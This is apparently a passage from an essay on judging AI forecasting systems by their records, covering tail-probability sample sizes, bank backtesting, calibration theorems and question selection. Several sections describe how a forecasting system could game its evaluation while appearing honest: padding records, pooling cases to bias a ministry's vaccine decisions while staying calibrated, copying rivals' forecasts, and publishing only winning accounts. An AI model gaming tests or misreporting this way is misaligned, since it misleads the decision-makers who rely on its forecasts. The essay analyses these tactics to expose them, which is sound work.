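Metaculus' Spring 2026 tournament had 297 questions. If the bots had given every event a probability below 1% and none had happened, the record would still have been two questions too short to support those forecasts, and about a tenth of the length needed for 0.1%.

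### Questions that share a cause

These counts assume independent events, but world events often share causes. Ten questions about whether bird flu will reach farms in ten neighboring states are closer to one question than to ten. If questions come in groups of m, and outcomes within a group have correlation ρ, the variance of the observed frequency grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of questions by that factor gives the effective number. For 300 questions in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 55.

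If 300 questions fall into groups of ten, and the questions in each group always turn out the same way, the record has only thirty independent observations. If no event occurs, the record then supports a probability below 9.5%, compared with below 1% for 300 independent questions. A weak correlation across the whole record can reduce the effective number of independent questions just as much. If every pair of questions has a correlation of 0.05, that number can never exceed 20, however many questions the system answers.

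Correlation between questions is also hard to see in quiet periods. A hundred questions, each on whether a different bank will fail this month, look independent in every month without a financial crisis.

AI forecasters can answer thousands of questions a day, and software can write the questions too, as it does for half of ForecastBench. But a thousand questions about next week's share prices mostly depend on the same few pieces of news, so adding more of them soon stops adding evidence.

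### What the scores register in the tail

A system that forecasts 0.1% when the true probability is 1% worsens its Brier score by only (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081 per question on average. GPT-5's lead over the market in Prophet Arena was 37 times that amount.

Forecasting 0.1% for events that happen 1% of the time lowers the expected log score by 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999), or about 0.014 per question. On Metaculus' scale that is 1.4 points, slightly more than the gap between the bot team and the Pros in spring 2026.

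But the log score penalizes a system for understating a risk only when the event happens. If the true probability is 1%, a system that forecasts 0.1% scores about 0.009 better than one that forecasts 1% on each question where nothing happens, and 2.3 worse when an event does happen. Over a hundred such questions, there is a 37% chance that nothing happens, and then the system that understates the risk has the better record under both rules.

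*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, by Nuño Sempere of the forecasting group Samotsvety, describes a world with a 2% chance each year of a pandemic or some other large catastrophe. One occurs every fifty years on average, and until then, people who forecast roughly 0% build a better record than people who forecast 2%. The catastrophe usually erases that lead, though Sempere's wording implies that the lead survives it. Under the Brier score, the 2% forecaster falls behind by 0.0004 in each quiet year and gains 0.0396 in the year of the catastrophe, which makes up for 99 quiet years. The 2% forecaster has about an 86% chance of being ahead after the first catastrophe.

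That doesn't help someone who has to choose between the two forecasters beforehand. The first 34 years are slightly more likely than not to pass without a catastrophe, and it would take 149 years without one to support "below 2%" at 95% confidence.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem long before AI forecasters existed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how to show that a program meets a standard often quoted for civil airliners, fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If the program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer started with no opinion about its failure rate, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so even odds of lasting another billion hours would require a billion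 hours of failure-free testing, about 114,000 years.

If none of the events in a forecaster's first 300 questions happened, an observer with no other information should give roughly even odds that none will happen in the next 300.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether a developer's past successes could make up the shortfall. If ten earlier products all met their targets, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one about an 8% chance of failure. That estimate assumes the new product resembles the old ones, and they knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are. They also worried about repairs, because a fix can introduce a new fault and only a long run afterwards can show that it did not. Replacing the language model inside an AI forecasting system changes far more than a repair does.

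Agreement between several systems is also weaker evidence than it seems. Experimenters asked separate teams to write programs for the same task, hoping the programs would have different faults. Combining them improved reliability, but much less than if they had failed independently, partly because inputs that made one program fail tended to be hard for the others. If ten bots agree on 0.1%, they may also have all missed the same thing.

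*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), applied the formula for runs without an event to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

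Few real fleets would avoid deaths altogether over such distances, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far cars would have to drive to measure their death rate to within 20%. They got 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires about 96 deaths, however many miles it takes to reach that number. By the same reasoning, it takes about 2,300 independent forecasts at 4% to confirm that rate to within 20% of its value, and about 96,000 to do the same at 0.1%.

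Records do support claims about more frequent failures. The Drive reports that researchers studied about 50 million driverless miles by the taxi company Waymo and found fewer crashes per mile than human drivers have, though their data were limited. Injuries are common enough that a few million miles can provide some evidence of how often they happen. But 50 million miles is less than a fifth of the distance Kalra and Paddock would require for a claim about deaths, even if nobody had died.

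Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, called the RAND report's calculation silly on a mailing list in December 2025, arguing that a hundred thousand cars driven an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the report was about what testing can show before that many cars are allowed on the roads. He added that aviation authorities know most large airliners have turned out to be safe, but have difficulty telling at certification whether a new type is one of the rare exceptions.

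Forecasting has the advantage that a test forecast harms nobody, so developers can put a system through thousands of questions before any ministry relies on it. But they can't make separate, rare events happen more often.

### How bank regulators use a record

Bank regulators let institutions rely on a model because of its record, and they have worked out the error rates of doing so. Each day a bank's model produces a value-at-risk, the loss that the next day's trading should exceed only 1% of the time. In effect the bank issues a 1% forecast every trading day. The Basel Committee writes international standards for banks, and its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set out how national supervisors should check these forecasts. Supervisors count the days in the last 250 trading days, about a year, when the loss exceeded the value-at-risk. These days are called exceptions,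 and an accurate model should have two or three.

A bank with up to four exceptions is in the green zone, and the supervisor takes no action. A bank with five to nine is in the yellow zone, where the supervisor normally makes it hold more capital against losses unless it can show its model is sound. A bank with ten or more is in the red zone, where the supervisor presumes the model is faulty, automatically raises the capital requirement and investigates.

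The Basel Committee published the probability of each number of exceptions for models of different quality, assuming that days are independent. Adding the probabilities within a zone gives a model's chance of landing in it.

| Share of days the model really covers | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
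| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

An accurate model leaves the green zone in about one year out of nine, while a model that predicts only half the large losses that occur stays in it 44% of the time. A green year is about twice as likely with the accurate model, so seeing one only roughly doubles the odds in that model's favor. The Basel Committee chose three zones because no single cut-off could reliably pass accurate models and reject inaccurate ones.

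The 1996 rules also multiplied a bank's own figure by at least three before using it to set capital, even in the green zone, and by four in the red zone. Under the current rules, the multiplier runs from 1.5 to 2. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* now also requires tests of individual trading desks, and a desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year has to use a standard formula instead of its own model.

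### The banks' models in 2007 and 2008

The financial crisis tested these records. FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter* reported that UBS had 16 exceptions in the third quarter of 2007, its first since 1998. A quarter has about 64 trading days, so losses that UBS had forecast for one day in 100 came on about one day in four. Credit Suisse had seven exceptions that quarter, after two in the first half of the year.

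UBS had gone more than 2,000 trading days without an exception. If the days had been independent and conditions had stayed the same, that run would have supported the claim that large losses came on fewer than 0.15% of days. But a model that covered 99% of days would have had about twenty exceptions by then, and the chance of having none was about two in a billion. The bank's forecasts had been far too cautious, but under its zone system the Committee penalizes banks only for having too many exceptions.

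UBS was not unusual. O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017), in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, found that large US banks' forecasts were too conservative before and after the crisis, but that during it there were too many exceptions, and they came in clusters. Tran and Tran, in *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis*, found that seven large international banks also overstated their risks in calm years, but their results for the crisis were mixed. Simple statistical models that raise the forecast after volatile days easily outperformed the banks' own models.

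Counting exceptions over a year cannot show whether a model responds to changing conditions. Denis Pelletier of North Carolina State University and his co-author made this criticism in research described in *Study Shows Bank Risk-Assessment Tool Not Responding Adequately to Market Fluctuations* (2009). They found that the regulators' tests did not detect models that failed to account for large market swings. A model can have the right number of exceptions over ten years and still be wrong during a month of large swings, when the bank most needs it.

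The Basel Committee foresaw part of this in 1996. It wrote that a sudden change in the markets could produce many exceptions "for the same reason", and that a supervisor might then treat them more leniently than ten separate failures. This is statistically fair, because exceptions with a common cause provide less independent evidence against the model. The quiet days in the years before the crisis also had a common cause, so they likewise provide less independent evidence in its favor.

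### What prior knowledge adds

A forecast can be judged on more than its record. Strigini considers the RAND calculation unrealistic because it leaves out the many precautions developers take before a car reaches the road, which are evidence too. He and his colleagues ask instead how much a run without accidents should add to the confidence people already had. The ministry also knows things not in the system's record, such as how often earlier strains of bird flu have infected people without spreading further.

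The 1993 paper shows how to count prior knowledge. After t₀ hours of testing without a failure, the probability that a program runs for another t hours without failing is ((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))ᵃ, where a and b describe what the observer believed before the test. If a is 1, prior knowledge counts exactly like b extra hours of faultless running. Someone who has tested for a thousand hours and needs even odds of the program lasting another million must then have prior knowledge worth 999,000 hours, so the test supplies only a thousandth of the total.

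Prior knowledge helps most when it narrows the possibilities. Suppose the ministry has good reason to think that events the system puts at 0.1% actually happen either 0.1% or 1% of the time, and considers the two rates equally likely. A run of 299 non-events then raises the probability that the true rate is 0.1% from 50% to 94%. Without that prior knowledge, supporting "below 0.1%" would take a record ten times as long. But if 0.3% is also possible, the same run is less than twice as likely under a rate of 0.1% as under 0.3%.

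A causal model can also break a rare event into steps that are common enough to check. Suppose an outbreak requires three steps in sequence, each with a 10% chance once the previous one has happened, so the outbreak has a 0.1% chance. With 100 past cases of each step, 300 in total, we could estimate that chance about as precisely as with 3,700 direct observations of whether an outbreak occurred. The gain is much smaller for a figure like the ministry's. If the steps have chances of 40%, 20% and 50%, which multiply to 4%, the same 300 cases give an estimate only slightly more precise than 300 forecasts at 4%, although questions with mid-range probabilities may be much easier to find.

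Engineers use this method to work out a machine's reliability from the reliability of its parts, and it has worked well for mechanical and electronic systems. Littlewood and Strigini trusted it less for software, because the engineer usually takes the list of steps from the design itself, so the list omits any mistake in the design. The ministry's chain of steps would have the same weakness. If the virus could also spread through a route nobody had listed, the product would be too low, and more data on the listed steps would not reveal the error.

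## How a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything

The third premise behind the ministry's trust is that its AI system could not have achieved its record without the skill. If the record shows only good calibration, this premise is false. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster that knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does, if it chooses some of its forecasts at random.

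The theorem guarantees a forecasting method that, with near certainty, brings the calibration error, measured as in the ten days of rain, below one percentage point, or any other margin, if the record is long enough. The method uses only past forecasts and past weather. It works even if an opponent who knows the method and has seen every earlier forecast picks the weather each day to make the forecaster look bad.

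The opponent can easily beat a forecaster who does not randomize. It can work out each forecast in advance, then make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 points. If the forecaster randomizes, the opponent has to choose the weather before it knows the forecast.

### A running tally for each probability

*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a method simple enough to carry out with a pencil and some dice. The forecaster uses only a fixed grid of probabilities, say 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and keeps a tally for each. The tally for 25% covers the days on which it forecast 25%. It is the number of those days that were wet minus the number that should have been, which is a quarter of them. So each wet day with that forecast adds 0.75 to the tally, and each dry one subtracts 0.25. A positive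 tally means it has rained too often after that forecast, and a negative one means it has rained too rarely.

Each morning the forecaster checks whether any value has a tally of exactly zero and, if one does, forecasts that value. Otherwise it finds two neighboring values where the lower has a positive tally and the upper a negative one, and picks one at random, with probability inversely proportional to the size of its tally. Such a pair always exists when no tally is zero. The tally for 0% can't be negative, because it can't rain on fewer than 0% of days, and the tally for 100% can't be positive, because it can't rain on more than 100% of them. So the tallies are positive at the bottom of the grid and negative at the top, and must change sign somewhere between.

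On the first five days, the forecaster tries each value once, because an untried value has a tally of zero. It forecasts 50%, 25%, 75%, 0% and 100%, and the weather is wet, dry, wet, wet and dry. The table continues from day six. When two pairs qualify, the forecaster uses the lower one.

| Day | Tally for 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Choice (with chances) | Forecast drawn | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
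| 6 | +1 | −0.25 | +0.5 | +0.25 | −1 | 0% (1/5) or 25% (4/5) | 25% | dry |
| 7 | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 | −1 | 0% (1/3) or 25% (2/3) | 25% | wet |
| 8 | +1 | +0.25 | +0.5 | +0.25 | −1 | 75% (4/5) or 100% (1/5) | 75% | dry |
| 9 | +1 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 50% (1/2) or 75% (1/2) | 75% | wet |
| 10 | +1 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | −1 | 50% (1/3) or 75% (2/3) | | |

The forecast jumps from 25% to 75% between day 7 and day 8 because the rain on day 7 turned the tally for 25% positive, which left 75% and 100% as the only suitable pair. The jump isn't based on any evidence about the weather on day 8. Foster and Hart call the procedure "backcasting", because it repairs the past record and predicts nothing. On a finer grid, a system working this way might give the ministry 4% for bird flu without needing to read the question, because events it had put at 4% had happened a little too rarely and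 events it had put at 3% a little too often.

To see why the method works, add up the squares of all the tallies. Let G(c) be the tally for the value c, and let a be 1 on a wet day and 0 on a dry one. A forecast of c changes the tally by a − c, so the sum of squares changes by

2G(c)(a − c) + (a − c)².

The last term is at most 1, so it adds at most t over t days, which is harmless. The other term can do real damage. A forecaster who says 50% every day through unbroken rain ends up with a sum of t²/4. But if the forecaster picks c₁ with probability p₁ and its upper neighbor c₂ with probability p₂, and sets the chances so that p₁G(c₁) + p₂G(c₂) = 0, the expected value of that term becomes

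2p₁G(c₁)(c₂ − c₁).

The weather, a, has dropped out of the expected value, so on day 6 in the table the term has an expected value of 0.1 whether it rains or not. A finer grid makes c₂ − c₁ smaller, so the tallies grow more slowly. Foster and Hart also describe a variant that uses average errors instead of tallies and guarantees a long-run calibration error of half the grid spacing, which is half a percentage point on a grid of whole percentages.

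The guarantee takes many forecasts to have an effect. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that the error of such randomized methods shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of forecasts, and that no faster rate is possible in general. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many forecasts.

Someone reading the forecasts would probably not notice the dice. Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, says of an earlier version that the randomization only hides the last digit, since the choice is always between neighbors such as 69% and 70%. The forecaster can do without randomness if the scorer smoothly blends nearby forecasts, such as 69.9% and 70%, instead of treating them as unrelated. Then, according to Foster and Hart, the forecaster stays calibrated even if the opponent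 sees each forecast before choosing the weather.

Foster and Hart argue that calibration is easy enough that it is unsurprising when real forecasters do it well. The election site FiveThirtyEight, for example, reported in 2019 that events it had given a 10% chance happened 9% of the time, over 107,962 forecasts. Foster and Hart do not claim that FiveThirtyEight or the superforecasters keep tallies.

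### Making the test harder

An obvious reply is to check calibration in more detail. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), a survey of the research that followed their theorem, gives the example of weather that repeats two dry days and two wet days forever. A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated overall, and also on odd days and even days separately. But it always rains after two dry days, so a scorer who checks only the days that follow two dry ones will find her miscalibrated.

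Adding many such checks wouldn't help. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showed in 2003 that an ignorant forecaster can eventually satisfy every check on an infinite list at once, including all the checks a computer program could carry out.

Also in 2003, Alvaro Sandroni extended the result beyond calibration. He considered tests that give a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts and are very likely to pass a forecaster who states the true probabilities, whatever they are. For every such test, some method of choosing forecasts at random is just as likely to pass on every possible sequence of outcomes.

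The reason is easiest to see in a one-day test that must pass a truthful forecaster at least 95% of the time. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain and it rains, the test can't fail her, because a truthful forecaster who said 10% would then fail 10% of the time. The test can fail her on a wet day only if she put the chance of rain at 5% or less, and on a dry day only if she put it at 95% or more. She can therefore always pass by saying 50%, even if she knows nothing about the weather.

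For longer tests, Sandroni models forecasting as a game between the forecaster and nature. A forecaster who knew the odds nature used to choose the weather could pass by announcing them, as any truthful forecaster would. The minimax theorem of game theory then implies that some randomized strategy lets a forecaster do as well without knowing the odds.

Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni proved the same for tests that may wait forever before accepting a forecaster, as long as they reject in finite time and use only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made. Eran Shmaya later showed that the finite-time condition is unnecessary. Keeping the test secret does not help much either. Foster and Vohra point out that a forecaster who knows roughly how the tester chooses can treat a secret test as a random choice among known ones, which is a test of the same kind. A ministry could still check an old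 record with a test that nobody had in mind when the system made its forecasts. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that no forecaster can prepare for every such test at once.

All these proofs assume that a truthful forecaster must pass the test whatever the true probabilities are. That includes someone who truthfully forecasts 50% for every toss of a fair coin. A ministry does not have to pass her, because her forecasts are no use to it. It can require a Brier score clearly better than the one earned by always forecasting the base rate. No method lets an ignorant forecaster meet this requirement on every sequence, since nobody can meet it on coin tosses. However, the ministry will also reject honest forecasters of events that nobody can predict.

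### Asking for forecasts about things that never happen

The theorems also assume that the test uses only the forecasts made along the way. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) drops that assumption. The expert must submit a complete theory before any outcome is known, giving a probability for the next event after every possible history, including those that never occur.

The tester starts from a fixed, infinite list of sequences of outcomes, chosen so that every finite run of weather is the beginning of some sequence on the list. For each theory, the tester draws a neighborhood around each listed sequence, consisting of all the unlisted sequences that share its opening. The tester makes the openings long enough that the theory gives the neighborhoods a combined probability as small as the tester likes. The test rejects the theory if the actual weather falls in these neighborhoods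 however small the tester makes them, so it almost never rejects a true theory. An ignorant expert who picks a theory at random is in a worse position, because the neighborhoods of nearly all the theories he might pick overlap around the listed sequences. Whatever his random method, there are sequences on which he is almost certain to fail.

A second version of the test can reject in finite time, but it must allow a small chance of rejecting a true theory. An ignorant expert fails on some sequences of outcomes, but those sequences may be unlikely. Olszewski and Sandroni say they are not claiming that an ignorant expert will probably fail, or that a theory that passes must be close to the truth. For any finite list of ways the world might work, an ignorant expert can choose a theory at random so that he almost certainly passes, whichever one is true. Foster and Vohra add that catching an ignorant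 expert could take an extremely long time.

AI systems suit this kind of test better than people do. A ministry could run a frozen copy of a system on as many invented histories as it liked, whereas no epidemiologist could say what she would forecast after every possible sequence of outbreaks. Using AI systems removes one practical obstacle, but a forecaster who knows nothing is still just as likely to pass.

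Another approach is to offer a contract on which a bluffer expects to lose money. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) analyzes one in which the expert receives a payment, names the outcome she thinks least likely, and pays a penalty if it occurs. Suppose the payment is 39, the penalty is 80, and one of two outcomes has a 75% chance, but nobody knows which. Someone who considers them equally likely expects to pay 40 in penalties, so she should refuse. An expert who can run a pilot study for 5 accepts if the study points to the likelier outcome three times out of four. She names the other outcome, which occurs 3/8 of the time, so she expects to pay 30 in penalties and gain 4 after paying for the study.

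The contract works only because the expert can find something out. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that if experts merely know more at the start, every ignorant person will also accept any contract that every expert would accept. Even when experts can learn, the contract deters only those ignorant people who are aware of how little they know, and overconfident ones still sign.

### Putting a rival on the same questions

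The most practical solution is to compare forecasters with each other. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed checking whether each forecaster is calibrated on the days when a rival made a particular forecast. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, the other always says 50%, and both are perfectly calibrated. But on the days when the first says 100%, it always rains, so the second forecaster's 50% is far too low.

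Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proved that a simple comparison can identify, within a fixed time, which of two forecasters is informed. Their test essentially checks which forecaster gave the higher probability to the whole sequence of events that occurred. In the imaginary city where each day's weather has an 80% chance of matching the day before, a truthful forecaster's log score beats that of someone who always says 50% by about 0.19 a day. After 24 days, the actual weather is typically about a hundred times as probable under her forecasts as under his. No other strategy would let him reliably reverse this. If her probabilities are right, the ratio of his probability to hers has an expected value of 1 at every point, so the chance that his ever reaches a hundred times hers is at most 1%.

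A proper score gives the same protection when both forecasters answer the same questions. Foster and Vohra stress that it can't validate a single forecaster, because the tester doesn't know how predictable the events are. A Brier score of 0.16 is the best possible in the city above but poor in one where the weather alternates every day.

Comparing two forecasters can show which one is informed only if one of them is. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that if neither knows the truth, both can pass a test designed to identify a forecaster who does, even with false forecasts.

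The other weakness appears when one forecaster can see another's forecasts. In a procedure Foster and Hart call "calibeating", the copier waits for the rival's forecast and then announces how often it has rained so far on days when the rival gave that same forecast. In the rain example, the copier would soon turn the extreme forecaster's 100% into about 80%, and in the long run it would earn the better Brier score despite knowing nothing about weather. Foster and Hart had earlier adapted the procedure to the log score, and in *Proper Calibeating* (2026) they prove that it works under every proper scoring rule that is smooth enough. Changing the scoring rule therefore doesn't stop a copier, but hiding the rival's forecasts does, and Metaculus hides those of its Pros.

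Limits on computing power can also protect a test against bluffers. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test that treats a string of outcomes as a large number followed by its possible factors, and fails any forecaster who did not expect the correct factors when they appear. A bluffer could pass only by factoring large numbers efficiently, and the security of many commercial codes depends on the assumption that nobody can. But this doesn't protect an ordinary calibration test, because outbreaks and elections don't encode factoring problems and the tally method needs almost no computing. Foster and Vohra draw a broader lesson, to be skeptical when a simple test passes a vastly more complicated forecaster. Their warning applies to any large language model whose developer offers a calibration chart as evidence.

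### Misreporting within a calibrated record

A forecaster who does know the probabilities can exploit the test in another way. Jain and Perchet study an expert who wants to sway decisions. The decision-maker takes her forecasts at face value as long as she passes a calibration test on the record so far. If she fails, the decision-maker stops listening, and she loses more than she could have gained by misreporting.

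They work out exactly which of her forecasts pass the calibration test in the long run, assuming that the pattern behind the events does not change over time. She can only tell the truth or group days with different true probabilities, in any proportions, and forecast their average for all of them, as the vague rain forecaster did. From this they prove their main theorem, that the most she can gain is what she would get in what economists call Bayesian persuasion, where an expert publicly commits in advance to a rule for turning what she knows into messages. Here the calibration test has the same effect as that commitment, even though nobody has made her commit to anything.

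Suppose the ministry orders vaccine whenever the forecast is at least 10%, and the system can distinguish strains with a 20% chance of spreading from strains with a 4% chance. A system biased toward orders can pool three strains at 20% with five at 4% and announce 10% for all eight. The forecasts are calibrated, but five of the eight orders are for strains the ministry would not have ordered vaccine for at 4%. A system biased against orders can pool three strains at 20% with six at 4% and announce 9.3% for all nine, which prevents every order, including the three the ministry needed. Calibration does stop the system from raising or lowering the average forecast, so if every strain had a 4% chance, it could not raise any forecast to 10%.

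Jain and Perchet give the example of a financial platform that forecasts whether the market will be in a high or a low state. The state persists from one day to the next with a 95% chance, so the true probability of a high state is always 5% or 95%. The platform gains a reputation from forecasts far from 50%, but vague forecasts keep users on the site longer while they look for more information. With suitable weights on reputation and time on the site, its best calibrated strategy is to announce only 15% and 85%. When the true probability is 5%, it announces 15% on eight days out of nine and 85% on the ninth. Of the days labeled 15%, eight-ninths then have a true probability of 5% and one-ninth a true probability of 95%, which averages 15%.

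Calling these forecasts "vague" understates the problem. One day in nine, the platform tells an investor that a high state is very likely when its own information makes that state very unlikely, and the calibration test will never detect this. The platform's expected Brier score is 0.1275, compared with 0.0475 for honest forecasts. But 0.1275 still looks excellent to anyone who doesn't know the honest score, since always answering 50% scores 0.25.

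An ignorant forecaster can also pass the calibration test, but Jain and Perchet show that an informed one can secure more for itself by misreporting while still passing.

Replacing the calibration test with experience doesn't necessarily help either. Jain and Perchet also consider a decision-maker who ignores calibration and, after each forecast, takes whichever action has worked best after that forecast in the past. In one example, the expert uses two labels honestly for the first half of the game and then swaps them. The decision-maker adjusts slowly, and the expert ends up with a payoff about 27% higher than the best she could get under the calibration test. A decision-maker who acts on calibrated forecasts has some protection, because over the long run he does at least as well as he would have by taking any single fixed action every time he heard a given forecast. That protection is much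 more useful to a shop that orders stock every day than to a ministry that decides about a pandemic once.

### Calibration claims about AI systems

Developers can use the mathematics legitimately. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (Marx, Kuleshov and Ermon, 2024) presents a framework that recalibrates an existing forecaster and guarantees calibration however the data change. Users can then take the forecaster's numbers at face value, which is convenient. But the added layer produces this calibration, and would do so even if the underlying model knew nothing.

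The theorems cast much less doubt on the tournament results, because Metaculus compares bots with Pros on the same questions. On its scale, someone who always answers 50% would score 19 points per question less than a forecaster who knows whether each question's chance is 80% or 20%. In spring 2026, the ten-bot team trailed the Pros by only 1.25 points per question. Unless the Pros knew very little, no system of tallies could have come so close, though bots that found good market prices could have.

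This protection depends on having a rival about as well informed as the system, so it will weaken as AI systems improve. A rival who always forecast 20% or 80%, and was right to do so given what he knew, would score 0.16 and lose to the financial platform's blurred forecasts of 15% and 85%. The platform would win the tournament even though it misled its users one day in nine. Only a forecaster who knew the 5% and the 95% could reveal what the platform was withholding.

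## What happens when the forecaster chooses its questions

Comparing forecasters on the same questions shows which ones are bluffing, but many forecasters choose which questions to answer. A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities on those questions, but it doesn't stop forecasters from choosing easy ones.

Suppose a mediocre forecaster says 80% for events that have a 95% chance of happening. Her expected Brier score is 0.07, of which 0.0225 comes from being 15 points off and 0.0475 from the unpredictability of the events. A perfect forecaster whose events are all coin flips scores 0.25. If they swapped questions and the mediocre forecaster was still 15 points off, she would score about 0.27 and the perfect forecaster about 0.05.

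### Skipping and padding

A forecaster who wants a good average should therefore decline some questions even when she knows the exact probability. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) show in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that if her average Brier score so far is p(1 − p), she should answer only when the chance of the event is below p or above 1 − p. If her average is 0.16, which is 0.2 × 0.8, she should skip every question between 20% and 80%. A forecast between 40% and 60% is certain to worsen her average, because it scores worse than 0.16 whether or not the event happens.

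A system can improve its average score by adding questions about unlikely events. If it has averaged 0.16 on a hundred questions, it can add 300 about events with a 1% chance, forecast 1% each time, and bring its average down to about 0.05. Every forecast is honest, but the system is no better at the original hundred questions.

Padding can also make a system look better calibrated than it is. Suppose a system gives 70% to 100 events and 80 of them happen, so it was underconfident. It then finds 14 questions that it knows will resolve No and gives those 70% too. Now 80 of 114 events have happened, which is 70%, and the system looks calibrated. Each dishonest forecast scores 0.49, which worsens the system's average Brier score from 0.17 to 0.21. Honest padding, however, improves the Brier score. If the system had answered 0% to those 14 questions, its average would have improved to 0.15.

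A forecaster judged on her average score still has a reason to skip questions, even after the crowd's score is subtracted from hers. In Sempere and Lawsen's example, the crowd puts an event at 5% and one forecaster knows for certain that it won't happen. If she answers 0%, she beats the crowd by only 0.0025. Good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by 0.05 or more on average, so answering would lower her average. Yet her answer could be useful, for example by saving a ministry the cost of ordering vaccines for an outbreak that won't happen.

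### Questions that resolve early

The questions in a record also depend on when it is checked, because it contains only those that have resolved. Suppose a system forecasts a hundred events, each with a 10% chance of happening in the next five years. After one year, about two have happened, and these are the only questions that have resolved. A system that honestly said 10% for every event then has a Brier score of 0.81, which is worse than the 0.01 of a system that said 90%. After five years, when all the questions have resolved, the honest system has a score of about 0.09, which is better than the other's 0.73.

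Forecasters have noticed this. One of the best on CSET-Foretell, a platform for policy questions, commented on a question about whether the US government would sue any of three technology companies by January 2025. "If this question resolves positively I will get a lot of points," he wrote, adding that it wouldn't resolve No for years and that he wouldn't care about his score by then.

Sempere and Lawsen show that the scoring rule on that platform, and on the public site Good Judgment Open, made the problem worse. The rule averaged a forecaster's score over the days a question was open, so early forecasts counted for more if the question resolved early. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in the next two weeks and otherwise cannot happen, but the question stays open for a year. The opening forecast with the best expected score is then 74%. They add that a question asked during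 the Cuban missile crisis about a nuclear exchange within two years could have had the same flaw.

The rule matters for the tournaments described earlier because Good Judgment recruited superforecasters from the top 2% on that site. Sempere and Lawsen guess that the distortion was small. Good Judgment told them it already knew about the flaw and that the platform its superforecasters use has a proper scoring rule. Metaculus avoids the flaw by scoring every day between an early resolution and the planned closing date as zero, so each day has the same weight whether or not the question resolves early.

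### One good record among many

A developer can also choose which record to publish. With 32 accounts, it can submit every possible combination of answers to five yes-or-no questions, each with complete confidence, so one account must get a perfect score. If the questions share a cause, the developer needs fewer accounts. For example, if the answers to ten questions all depend on whether a ceasefire holds, two accounts are enough, one predicting that it holds and the other that it collapses. The developer can then delete the account that was wrong and advertise a system that got all ten questions right.

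The trading profits that AI developers reported in 2026 are selected records, since traders choose which bets to make and whether to talk about them. According to Hindustan Times, one of the developers behind the startup Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, the sixth-best return in that market's history. Another startup, FutureSearch, had gained 6% since June on a portfolio of $100,000.

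Luck is an unlikely explanation for the larger gain if it came from a great many separate bets, as the trader's own account in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* suggests. AI systems like his can bet on hundreds of markets a week. With only a few bets, luck would be more plausible. A trader who bets at fair odds has at most a one in 55,000 chance of turning $35 into $1.94 million, but if several hundred thousand people tried, a few might succeed, and they are the ones who would make the news. Asked whether he could do it again, the trader said no, because there was only so much easy money on Kalshi and his AI had already taken it.

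So the system probably did find many mispriced markets, but that takes a different skill from answering whatever a ministry asks. A system that spots an error in one market out of twenty and has no advantage in the rest could still make a lot of money, but its answer to a randomly chosen question would usually be no better than the market's. In the Metaculus Cup, where a high rank requires answering most of the questions, Preseen's bot came third in the spring but had fallen to fortieth partway through the summer. Luck accounts for some of that drop, since each Cup has only about fifty questions.

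A system that trades well must be able to pick out, to some degree, the questions where its forecasts are better than other people's. A ministry could make some use of this selectiveness by asking the system whether it would bet on its own 4% forecast, and how much.

A forecaster can also profit by moving the market. Sempere and Lawsen recount how in 2017 an unknown pollster called Delphi Analytica published a poll showing the musician Kid Rock ahead of a sitting senator in Michigan. On the betting site PredictIt, shares in the senator's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. Anyone who knew the poll was worthless could have bought shares at the low price, though a political scientist who investigated thought the pollster probably cared more about fooling the press than about making money.

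### Prizes for coming first

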